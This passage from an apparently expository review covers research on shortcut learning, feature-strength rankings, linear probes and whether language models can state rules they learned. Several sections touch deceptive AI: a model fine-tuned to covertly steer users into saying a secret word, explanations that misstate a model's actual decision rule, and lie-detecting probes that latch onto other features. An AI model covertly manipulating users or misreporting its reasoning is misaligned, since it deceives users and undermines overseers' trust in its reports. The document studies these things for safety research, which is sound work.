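A model can also rely on a shortcut that predicts the labels less well than another feature does. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it agrees with the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). In artificial data, they paired a feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time with one that agreed 85% of the time. When they made the signal of the 85% feature 64 times as large, networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. In images, enlarging the object that carried a feature had a similar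 effect.

### A test with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether extractability predicts the outcome of this kind of training too. GPT-2 received the openings of film reviews and wrote the rest. It earned a high reward for a positive continuation if the opening had the intended feature, and for a negative one if it didn't. A separate model scored the sentiment.

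The features were toy rules about the opening. The last column of the table gives the share of counterexamples at which GPT-2 scored well on openings that had only the shortcut:

| Intended feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | Starts with a hyphen | 0.19 | 50% |
| Rating above 6 out of 10 | Has the word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
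| "Film" instead of "movie" | Starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Has "$", placed after any "#" | Has "#" | 1.33 | None |
| Has "$", placed before any "#" | Has "#" | 1.58 | None |
| Starts with a hyphen | Even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | 5.64 | None |

Extractability predicts this order exactly, and the hyphen and the space count swap roles between the first and last rows. Cruz and colleagues report similar patterns for a larger GPT-2 model and for a task about toxic language.

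The last column makes the results look better than they are. The training data never included openings with the intended feature but without the shortcut, and GPT-2's results on those were mixed. More counterexamples helped in the rating task, but in most other tasks they didn't lead GPT-2 to the right behaviour. This is understandable, because the rule "has both features" also fits every training example.

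The result for counting spaces is especially doubtful. With many counterexamples, GPT-2's reward dropped sharply on openings that had both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative continuations regardless of the opening, which would also earn a high reward when only the shortcut was present. They also excluded training runs that did badly on openings with neither feature. The experiment supports the idea that reinforcement learning favours easily extracted features, but it used one old family of small models and six pairs of features.

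### Simplicity bias as compression

Extractability and evidence can be combined in one calculation. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A description has two parts, the rule and whatever the rule fails to predict:

total cost = cost of the rule + number of examples × average extra cost per label

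A complicated rule costs more at the start but may save bits on every label. It becomes the cheaper choice when the dataset is large enough for the savings to cover the extra cost:

examples needed = (cost of complex rule − cost of simple rule) ÷ bits saved per label

If the simple rule takes 100 bits to describe, the complex one takes 1,000, and the complex one encodes each label in 0.3 fewer bits, the switch to the complex rule comes at 900 ÷ 0.3 = 3,000 examples. In an ambiguous training set, both rules fit every label perfectly, so the complex one saves no bits and the switch never comes.

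The formula also gives counterexamples a price. If a shortcut is wrong on a share q of the labels, the extra cost per label is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits, assuming the description also takes the error rate into account. For a rule that is otherwise perfect, this gives:

| Counterexamples | Training examples | Share | Total extra cost of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 81 bits |
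| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 114 bits |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.01% | 147 bits |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 808 bits |

Ten counterexamples add about as many bits to the shortcut's total in a large dataset as in a small one, although their share is a hundred times smaller. Ten times as many counterexamples at the same share add roughly ten times as many bits. On this account, an experimenter who wants to rule out a shortcut should pay more attention to the number of counterexamples than to their percentage.

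Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, but the digit's colour also predicted the label, though less reliably than its shape. They estimated how hard each rule was to learn, using a method like the one for extractability. They then predicted the dataset size at which the network would switch from colour to shape, and compared it with the size at which networks did switch. They did the same for a watermark that was more reliable than the shape but harder to learn. Across all their settings, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

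The watermark experiments show that more training data doesn't always help a network learn the intended rule. With enough images, the networks switched from using the digit's shape to using the watermark, which was useful in the training data but would have failed elsewhere.

Real networks also changed more gradually than the theory predicts, often using both features near the switching point. Marty and colleagues considered only features that can be cleanly separated, and they didn't test language models.

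The theory also leaves out how long training takes. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether an unknown subset of bits contained an even or odd number of ones, a task much like the rule about counting spaces. When the number of training steps was fixed, a larger set of examples could slow learning so much that final accuracy fell. The effect weakened but didn't disappear when training time grew with the dataset.

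Paren also notes that researchers disagree about what makes a feature simple. Some measure simplicity by how well a linear probe can detect the feature before training, others by the size of the model needed to learn it or the length of the shortest program that computes it. These measures probably agree in many cases, but a prediction that a model will learn the simpler rule depends on which measure the researcher chose.

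### A strength score for each feature

An approach from August 2026 avoids defining simplicity. Researchers let 37 features compete in pairs and worked out a strength for each one from the results, as chess organisations do for players. The features came in five kinds:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Surface | Contains code; has many numbers; has many negative words |
| Style | Is in Spanish; uses the first person; is formal; is emotional |
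| Structure | Asks questions; tells a story; argues for a position |
| Content and behaviour | Makes a false claim; gives harmful advice; agrees with a user's mistake |
| Inserted marks | Contains the planted word "walnut"; is in all capitals; is in leetspeak ("l34rn" for "learn") |

Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could fill all four groups of a crossed design. The researchers trained on both possible pairings for each, which made 1,326 contests. For language and code, for example, one contest used Spanish code against English prose, and the other used English code against Spanish prose.

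Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the right features. A short program added most of the inserted marks. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the whole of Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, to assign each passage to category X or Y. Separately, they trained a linear probe on the original model's activations, averaged over all tokens in each passage.

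They scored each contest on the two groups of passages held back from training, where the features disagreed. The score was the average log-odds in favour of one feature, measured in nats. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, 2.3 nats means odds of about 10 to 1, and 4.6 nats about 100 to 1.

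The researchers then looked for one number per feature such that

expected score of A against B = strength of A − strength of B

Suppose three features have strengths of 9, 5 and 2. The first should beat the second by 4 nats and the third by 7, and the second should beat the third by 3. Only the differences matter, so adding 10 to every strength would not change these predictions. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict the result of a game.

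Such a ranking works only if, when feature A beats B and B beats C, A usually also beats C. This held in 98.4% of such groups of three with fine-tuning and 99.7% with the probe. To test the strengths on new pairs, the researchers left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the others, and predicted which feature would win. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with the probe.

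These predictions apply to new pairs of known features. An experimenter with a new rule would first have to test it against some of the 37 known features to find its strength. The researchers also checked whether some unrelated property of the passages decided the contests. Length predicted 53% of the winners, and topic and paragraph layout predicted 50%, no better than guessing. A predictor based only on which words occurred reached 67%, which the researchers attribute to features such as language and code, whose vocabularies are very different.

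Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest.

### Why a linear probe follows the larger shift

The probe's preferences have a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose that feature A moves the average activations of a passage by +**a** when it is present and −**a** when it is absent, where **a** is a list of numbers with one entry per activation. Feature B moves them by +**b** or −**b** in the same way. Measured from the overall average, the four groups are at these positions:

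| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | **a** + **b** (training, label X) | **a** − **b** (test) |
| A absent | −**a** + **b** (test) | −**a** − **b** (training, label Y) |

The probe in these experiments was strongly regularised, meaning that its training penalised large weights. Such a probe ends up with weights roughly proportional to the difference between the averages of the two training groups, which points in the direction **a** + **b**. For a passage with A but not B, its score (the weighted sum of the activations) is

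(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) = |**a**|² − **a** · **b** + **b** · **a** − |**b**|² = |**a**|² − |**b**|²

The two middle terms cancel. If A causes the larger shift, the score is positive and the probe outputs X, in line with A. For a passage with B but not A, the score is equally large but negative, so the probe outputs Y, again in line with A.

With only two activations, the shifts might be **a** = (3, 1) and **b** = (1, 2). Their squared lengths are 9 + 1 = 10 and 1 + 4 = 5, and the probe's weights are (4, 3). A passage with A but not B is at (2, −1), so its score is 4 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = 5, which is the difference between the squared lengths, 10 − 5. The probe labels both training groups correctly, with scores of 25 and −25, so you can't tell from its training accuracy that it will follow A.

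Like the strength formula, the score is the difference between two numbers, one for each feature. For a probe, a feature's strength is roughly proportional to the square of the shift it causes. The researchers found that measured shifts predicted the probe's feature strengths well, even for artificial features such as all capitals and a planted string of random characters.

Averaging over tokens favors features that affect the whole text. If a planted word changes the activations of one token in a passage of 150 tokens, it moves the average by 1/150 of that change. A feature that changes every token by the same amount moves the average 150 times as far, which makes it 22,500 times as strong when strength is measured as the square of the shift. The real difference is smaller, because a planted word can also affect the activations of the tokens after it.

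The derivation assumes that the two shifts add up, which is only approximately true. It also assumes that the two features always agree in training. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models are relatively free of shortcut bias, which seems to conflict with a probe following the larger shift. In their data, however, the two features sometimes disagreed, so a linear model could learn from the labels how much weight to give each one. In an ambiguous training set, where the features always agree, the labels provide no information about these weights, so they depend on the sizes of the shifts.

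### Where fine-tuning differs

The rankings for fine-tuning and the probe had a correlation of only 0.63, down from 0.87 in an earlier round with 21 features. Most of the disagreement came from the inserted marks and the safety-related features that the researchers added later. Fine-tuning was much more sensitive to inserted marks than the size of their shifts would suggest.

The researchers couldn't establish why. A fine-tuned model might use attention to find a single mark anywhere in the passage and carry that information to the last token before its answer. In line with this, shifts in the activations at that token had a correlation of 0.85 with the fine-tuning strengths.

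Reversing the pairing also sometimes changed which feature the fine-tuned model sorted by. After training on confident, happy texts against hesitant, sad ones, the model sorted by mood, but after training on confident, sad texts against hesitant, happy ones, it sorted by confidence. The same kind of reversal occurred between sycophancy and hedging, and between sycophancy and the use of parentheses. A single strength per feature can't explain these reversals. They were more common when the two features were related inside the model, but not all related features showed them. The probe hardly ever showed them, as the derivation predicts. With the reversed pairing, its weights point in the direction **a** − **b**, so the score for a passage with both features is (**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**), which is again |**a**|² − |**b**|².

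When two features were almost equally strong, the model often learned neither during fine-tuning. In about 40% of these training runs, it gave the same answer to nearly every passage. As with MSGS, repeated runs on the same data could produce different results, sometimes even models that relied on different features.

### Helping the weaker feature

The researchers tried several ways to make the model learn the weaker feature. One was to name it in the prompt, for example by telling the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they used and to ignore every other property. With fine-tuning, this usually moved the result towards the named feature. Naming some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, moved the result away from them, perhaps because they had no room to gain.

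Naming a feature in the instruction had almost no effect on the averaged probe, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced the activations of all the passage's tokens. The instruction apparently changed how the model answered without much changing how it represented the passage.

Naming a habit in the training prompt can have the opposite effect when a model is learning a way of writing, making the model less likely to keep that habit. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Spanish replies in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always respond in Spanish.", the model later wrote mostly in capitals but not in Spanish. When the prompt named the capitals instead, the model mostly learned to write in Spanish. The prompt probably already produced the named habit, so training did less to make it permanent. In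 the classification task, by contrast, the instruction told the model what the labels meant.

The selective effect may be fragile. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with the same model and new Spanish replies in capitals. Every prompt about style suppressed both habits, even when it named only one. An irrelevant fact in the prompt did not have this effect, so the content of the prompt mattered.

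Researchers in the August 2026 study also made the losing feature more intense, for example by making every sentence of a passage false. This moved the fine-tuned model by about 3.7 nats on average, enough to reverse 58% of the close contests but not the clear ones. It moved the probe by about 0.22 nats and reversed only one of its 663 contests. In one fine-tuning contest between first-person voice and lying, a third-person passage included the claim that "the largest muscle is the eardrum". The model still labelled the passage by its lack of first-person words, at 8 nats, or odds of about 3,000 to 1.

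Counterexamples also helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the training data, both in fine-tuning and with the probe. The compression calculation predicts this.

In another experiment, the researchers trained on three of the four groups. For example, if the intended rule is "has a past-tense verb" and the shortcut is "contains 'the'", they would add sentences like "The dog sleeps", labelled 0, and test on sentences like "A dog slept". Adding the third group moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats, and led to the right answers on the fourth group in 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 nats stronger, and it made almost no difference when the shortcut was leetspeak. Some of the failures may have occurred because the combined rule "contains 'the' and has a past-tense verb" still fits all the labels.

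### Why lying is a weak feature

Most of the failures with three training groups involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI ranked near the bottom at every depth where the researchers trained probes, while the ranks of other features changed with depth. Lie detectors are therefore especially likely to detect an accompanying feature instead of lying.

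The model may have failed to follow lying partly because a passage counted as lying if it contained a single clearly false claim, while a formal or emotional style affects most of a passage's sentences. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model also failed when every sentence was false. A small model may also recognise fewer falsehoods than a large one. All the safety-related features became stronger when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, with a large improvement for harmful advice and smaller ones for the others. Naming the feature in the prompt worked well at this size, even for lying.

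### Other models and other kinds of training

The strengths would be of limited use if they applied only to one small model with one kind of training. The researchers therefore repeated parts of the experiment in other settings, using the earlier 21 features for several of these checks:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Four other models, linear probe | Correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the original ranking |
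| The same four models, fine-tuning | Correlation of 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Training in a chat format | Same winner in 91 of 100 pairs |
| Training a reward model, which scores replies | Same ranking |
| Training the model to write differently for the two groups | Same winner in all clearly decided pairs |
| Training on preferences between replies | Same winner in clearly decided pairs |
| Examples in the prompt | Correlation of about 0.63, with much smaller margins |
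| Six features at once | Ranking only partly holds |

The other models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The higher correlations for the probe suggest that different models represent these features in similar ways, but that fine-tuning adds differences.

The results for generated text matter most for toy-rule tests because they link how a model labels text to how it behaves. The researchers trained the model to be cheerful after one group of passages and gloomy after the other, or truthful after one and false after the other. On new passages where the two features disagreed, its behaviour usually followed the feature that had won in the labelling tests. Refusals, caution and disclosure of information also tended to follow the winning feature. These comparisons used pairs of features with a clear winner, so they provide little evidence about pairs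 that were closely matched.

The evidence for in-context learning is weaker because it comes from only 32 pairs, and Qwen3-1.7B could barely learn to classify from examples in a prompt. With six features at once, fine-tuning and the probe agreed less, and their agreement depended on where in the model the researchers placed the probe. This is a serious limitation because real training data has far more than two features that could predict the labels.

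People designed the experiments and wrote the report, but AI agents did most of the work. The researchers read the agents' reports, spot-checked that the code reproduced the main numbers and ran an automated review, but didn't review the code in detail. They considered the project slightly less rigorous than a halfway report from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The lead researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but was about 80% confident in the overall account. He was most concerned about the generated passages, because he had looked through only some of them. Many separate checks support the broad ranking, but findings that rest on one comparison, such as the 12.7-nat limit, need repeating.

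### Shortcuts in ordinary datasets

Shortcuts also affect models trained on ordinary data, where nobody has planted them. *UNMASK* (2026) identifies ten shortcuts in MNLI, the dataset behind the lawyer-and-judge mistake. The three with the largest effects all concerned word overlap and changed the predictions of two classifiers by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often preferred replies with redundant spacing. Neither study tested whether strength scores would have predicted these shortcuts.

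*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) compared two planted shortcuts in a film-review dataset. In one version, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Singh fine-tuned two models with about 1 billion parameters each and tested them on sentences without the shortcut. When 99% of the training sentences had the capitals shortcut, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma 3 1B's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Accuracy fell less with the speaker labels, and Gemma still scored 84.2%.

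Speaker labels did less harm than capitals, even though linear probes could easily read them from both models' activations, so ease of reading alone doesn't explain the harm. Singh found that a shortcut did more harm when its probe pointed in a similar direction to the sentiment probe, as the capitals probe did. The difference also fits the strength experiments, since capitals change the whole sentence and a speaker label changes only its beginning. But Singh used a single random seed, and two shortcuts are too few to decide between these explanations.

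## Asking the model to state the rule it learned

Experimenters can work out which rule a model follows by testing it on chosen texts, but it would be quicker to ask the model. Researchers call the model's statement of its rule an articulation. Developers would also like to ask models what else they learned in training, including habits that nobody meant to teach them. With a toy rule, they can check whether the model's answer is true.

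### How to ask and how to grade the answer

The procedure has three steps:

1. Confirm that the model follows the rule on new texts, including altered texts that separate the rule from similar ones. If the model never learned the rule, its failure to state it is not a failure of self-description.
2. Ask for the rule, either as a multiple-choice question or in free text.
3. Check whether the statement predicts the model's labels on new and altered texts.

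Suppose a model has learned a rule from labelled examples and gives the answers in the second column below. The other columns show what three possible statements of its rule would predict:

| Text | Model's answer | "Has a first-person pronoun" | "Has a personal tone" | "Contains the word 'I'" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our office closes at noon. | yes | yes | no | no |
| I hereby accept the terms. | yes | yes | no | yes |
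| Darling, you look wonderful! | no | no | yes | no |
| The office closes at noon. | no | no | no | no |

The statement about pronouns predicts all four answers, the one about "I" predicts three, and the one about tone predicts only the last. If the model had answered "no" to the first text, the statement about "I" would have been the accurate one, even if the experimenter had intended the pronoun rule. The grader therefore has to compare the statement with what the model does. Even a statement that predicts every label may not describe how the model works, since different processes can produce the same labels.

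Multiple choice is easier to grade, but a model that guesses between two options will be right half the time. Sherburn and colleagues also warn that a model might pick whichever option most resembles the texts. Free-text answers are unlikely to be right by chance, but a person or another model has to judge whether differently worded statements mean the same thing.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions:

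gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If a reader predicts 70% of the answers without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.5, so the explanation has removed half of the reader's errors. A misleading explanation gives a negative gain. This score gives credit to partly right explanations, which would count as failures if explanations were marked only right or wrong.

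### ArticulateRules

Sherburn and colleagues did most of their work on the ArticulateRules dataset by June 2023. It has 29 types of rule, including "starts with the word W", "contains the words W and W′", "contains a digit" and "does not contain the word W". Each text is a string of five lower-case words or numbers, labelled "True" or "False". When the researchers solved the tasks by hand, they needed 16 examples, eight per label, to work out the hardest rules.

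They also wrote 15 kinds of alteration to test whether a model had learned exactly the intended rule. Four of them look like this:

| Rule | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "cat" and a digit | pig dog 4 cat lizard | pig dog 4 gato lizard |
| Contains "paris" | song rome rain snow paris | song rome rain snow parisian |
| Has "fire" in second place | gate fire bird clay shoe | gate bird clay shoe fire |
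| Repeats "frog" | coal frog leaf frog pear | coal frog leaf fro g pear |

A model that relied on meaning might accept "gato" (Spanish for "cat"), and one that looked only for a string of letters would accept "parisian".

In the first experiment, the models learned from 64 labelled examples in the prompt, half of them altered. For each model, Sherburn and colleagues picked the three rules on which it labelled ordinary texts best, then asked it to label altered texts and state the rules. Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller versions of GPT-3.

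| Model | Labels on ordinary texts | Labels on altered texts | Rule by multiple choice | Rule in free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 96% | 82% | 51% | 0% |
| Babbage | 92% | 73% | 51% | 0% |
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

With 32 prompts per rule, Curie's 1% was one correct answer out of 96. The three smaller models often mislabelled altered texts, so they may not have learned the rules they were asked to state. Only the results for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are a fair test of the third step.

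The increase from 7% for GPT-3 to 72% for GPT-4 is large, but each model was tested on its own best three rules, so the two may have been describing different rules. GPT-4 had also been trained to follow instructions, which GPT-3 had not. The 72% covers only the three rules GPT-4 applied best, so it could have done worse on the other 26.

### GPT-3 after fine-tuning

GPT-3 labelled ordinary texts with more than 90% accuracy for only five of the 29 rules when it learned from the prompt alone. Clearer prompts, more examples and written reasoning didn't help much. Sherburn and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 300 examples, after which it exceeded 90% accuracy for 20 rules. They kept the ten rules on which it now made no mistakes and fine-tuned it again on 500 altered texts. It then labelled both ordinary and altered texts with more than 90% accuracy for all ten.

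All 200 of the model's free-text attempts to state a rule were wrong, and it scored above 50% on the multiple-choice questions for only six of the ten rules.

The researchers then trained the model on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, doing this for each rule in turn so that the model couldn't simply repeat an answer from training. It gave some correct free-text answers for three rules, but its accuracy exceeded 15% for only one. Multiple-choice accuracy improved more, to above 50% for nine rules and above 90% for four. Paraphrased explanations and worked reasoning didn't significantly improve the free-text answers.

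GPT-3 may not have learned all ten rules exactly. Sherburn and colleagues tested the model on kinds of alteration they had left out of its training data, one kind at a time. Accuracy stayed above 90% for all ten rules with inserted instructions, for six with inserted spaces, and for only three with Markdown formatting. For some rules, then, the model had probably learned to handle particular alterations instead of the general rule. But this can't fully explain why GPT-3 failed to state the rules, because it also couldn't state the three it still applied accurately with Markdown formatting.

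Even after fine-tuning, GPT-3 was given 32 labelled texts with each question, twice as many as the researchers had needed to find the rule themselves. It therefore failed even to work out the rule from examples in its prompt. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have tried hard enough, and that explanations of ten rules gave the model little variety to learn from.

### Self-description in newer models

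GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. Current models could probably infer most of the rules in ArticulateRules from examples easily, but recent tests show that they still describe their own behaviour unreliably.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) asked 18 models questions such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer, then ran both prompts several times to check. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to one arithmetic problem. Both predicted that inserting a misleading statement would not change their answer, but with it, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten.

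Another of Zeng and colleagues' tasks resembles a toy rule about the model's own writing. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would use at least one function from a given list, but only one of five solutions did. This shows that a model can be wrong about a very simple property of its own output, although five samples give only a rough estimate and the case was chosen to illustrate a failure.

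High scores on such questions can be misleading, because if edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare each model with a simple predictor that knows only the overall rates. Most capable models beat this predictor on some tasks but were far from perfect, and stronger models weren't consistently better at describing themselves. In an earlier study of rules over several attributes, four models from 2024 and early 2025 never named exactly the right attributes.

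Mayne and colleagues report more encouraging results. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, profiles of people and asked the models to make a decision about each person, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain it. Other models then used each explanation to predict what the original model would decide on a similar profile. Every model's explanations helped, removing between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, but they fell far short of fully stating the model's rule.

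Some explanations were badly wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle. Across the models, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every reader to the wrong prediction.

### Reading the rule off the examples

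When the labelled examples are in the prompt, a correct statement of the rule is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone can look for a pattern in 64 labelled texts. In ArticulateRules, the labelling questions and the questions about the rule were separate prompts, so the model didn't have to label anything before stating the rule. GPT-4 could have answered as an outside reader would, without any information about how it labels texts. Sherburn and colleagues say that their test can't distinguish this from self-knowledge.

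The same problem affects experiments that seem to depend on a model's internal state. Some researchers calculated labels from a model's own activations, showed that the model could learn to predict them from examples, and took this as evidence that it could observe its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) repeated this with descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby that you love or hate her. The labels came from a linear probe trained to separate ethical from unethical actions, so a model could predict them by judging the actions, without observing its activations.

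To remove this clue, Singh and colleagues trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels. The new labels still came from the model's activations but no longer matched an obvious feature of the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. For a second kind of label, simple classifiers given only the input's word embeddings did as well as the model. So the original successes didn't require the model to detect anything inside itself.

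Researchers use the term "privileged access" for information about a model that the model has but an outside observer doesn't. Fine-tuning gives a better test of it, because the experimenter can ask about the rule in a new conversation that doesn't include the training examples. The model may still find clues in the question or in the first few words of its own answer.

### The HELLO experiment

A small experiment from early 2025 shows how hard it is to exclude such clues. In *A Novel Emergence of Meta-Awareness in LLM Fine-Tuning*, rife, a user of the forum LessWrong, fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten replies, each with five lines whose first letters spelled "HELLO". The lines of one reply, about gravity, began with "History", "Every", "Legend", "Later" and "Observations". None of the replies mentioned the pattern.

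In a new conversation, rife greeted the model with "hello" and asked what was special about its response pattern. Sometimes the second line of the reply explained that every line started with the next letter of "Hello". The model had written only one complete line by then, so it couldn't have worked out the pattern by reading five finished lines. For rife, this was evidence that the model could describe a habit it had only seen demonstrated. In *Revisiting some OOR results*, Ingebretsen (2025) likewise wrote that the model "totally knows" about the pattern, but allowed that other explanations were possible.

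Other users soon suggested that fine-tuning might have taught the model to pay attention to the first letters of its lines without giving it a description of the whole pattern. If the first line started with H and the second with E, the model could guess the rest, especially since the user had just written "hello".

One commenter tested this on GPT-4o without the fine-tuning, helping it only with an instruction to pay close attention to the first letter of each line. When asked rife's question, the model wrote lines that spelled HELLO and named the word in the third line. In related trials, it readily continued the pattern when the user's message contained "hello", but not when the commenter removed the greeting.

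This doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model was guessing, because the instruction gave the untuned model half of the answer. The fine-tuned model must have learned from its training that first letters mattered. Still, the experiment shows that a model can describe the HELLO pattern correctly without knowing the whole pattern.

Without the greeting, rife's model named the pattern in the third line at the earliest. The letters H, E and L were already visible by then, and "hello" is an obvious guess. A less common word would be a better test, but ten examples that spelled "ICANSEE" didn't even teach the model to produce the pattern, and a later attempt with 250 examples failed too. A higher learning rate eventually seemed to help the model reproduce a pattern, but rife reported no success in getting it to describe a less common word.

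Another commenter suggested training on "HELMET" instead. A model that could describe its training would answer "HELMET", whereas one that guessed from the first three letters would probably answer "HELLO". For the original word, both explanations predict the same answer.

### Asking a second model

Researchers can also test for privileged access by asking a second model about the first:

1. Record how model A behaves.
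2. Train model A and a different model, B, on the same facts about A's behaviour.
3. Ask both models to predict or describe A's behaviour in new cases.

If A does better than B, it may be using information that B couldn't get from the training data. If they do equally well, the training data is enough to explain A's success.

The researchers who introduced this test in 2024 found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models predicted simple properties of their own answers better than a second model did. Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each model's behaviour. Both improved considerably, but neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

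Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models explaining their own behaviour either. Qwen sometimes explained Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although in one comparison, between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each model did have an advantage in explaining itself. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models tried to tell whether a text was generated at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. They did no better than guessing, whether the text was their own or another model's.

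Mayne and colleagues did find that a model's own explanations helped readers more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. But the other models had not been trained on the first model's decisions, so they knew less about it. The advantage may also come from having the same preferences as the model being explained. A very similar model might then do equally well without any access to the first model's internal state.

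In the second-model test, if A and B both train on labels for "contains 'the'", both will learn the rule, and both could state it correctly from self-knowledge or from memory of the training data. An ambiguous training set makes the comparison more informative. Suppose "the" and the past tense always appear together in training, and later tests show that A follows "the" while B follows tense. If each model names its own rule, the training data can't explain why their answers differ.

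A model might still both sort by tense and guess "tense" because tense is more noticeable to it. The best comparison would therefore be between two fine-tuning runs of the same model that ended with different rules, which sometimes happens when two features are closely matched. Both runs start with the same bias in what they guess, so any difference in their statements must come from the fine-tuning.

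### Learned behaviours that models can describe

For Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, the learned behaviour was an attitude to risk. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions, such as a choice between a guaranteed $50 and a 50% chance of $100, and always made the riskier option correct. The questions avoided words such as "risk" and "safe". In a new conversation, they asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in a single word:

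| Model | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| Trained on risky choices | "Bold" (54%), "Aggressive" (23%), "Reckless" (20%) |
| Trained on safe choices | "Cautious" (100%) |
| No fine-tuning | "Balanced" (34%), "Cautious" (29%), "Calculated" (11%) |

The two models were fine-tuned on the same questions with opposite answers, so the wording of the questions can't explain the difference. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

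GPT-4o could also describe a more complicated goal. Betley and colleagues trained it to get users to say a secret word, such as "bark", while never using the word itself. The word never appeared in the training conversations, but the model later picked it from a list of 100 words with more than 90% accuracy.

In another version, the secret word depended on a code in the user's message. When asked whether its behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.95. But models trained on the same conversations with random codes gave this answer a probability of 0.75, so most of the 0.95 didn't come from learning the link between the code and the word. The models trained with that link also couldn't name the code that went with a given word.

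These results are better evidence of self-description than the HELLO case, but the model could have produced them without examining itself. After training on risky choices, it also described a user's friend Lucy as fairly risk-seeking, though less strongly than itself. Fine-tuning may have made risk-seeking more prominent throughout the model, affecting its choices and its descriptions of both itself and Lucy. The effect on its descriptions of other people almost disappeared when Betley and colleagues added examples of ordinary choices by six other people, so the model could learn to distinguish itself from them.

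The change inside the model can be very simple. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced this kind of self-description with one of the smallest possible adapters, a set of added weights trained in place of the model's own. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect. This fits the idea that one change can influence both what the model does and how it describes itself.

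*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets such results as a sign of privileged access and cites another experiment that is harder to explain by a general trait. Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The models could later report the weights accurately without seeing their own decisions. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense. Singh and colleagues consider this experiment well controlled, but note that the model may have been reporting stored knowledge about itself instead of observing its decisions as it made them.

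### Rules that models follow without stating them

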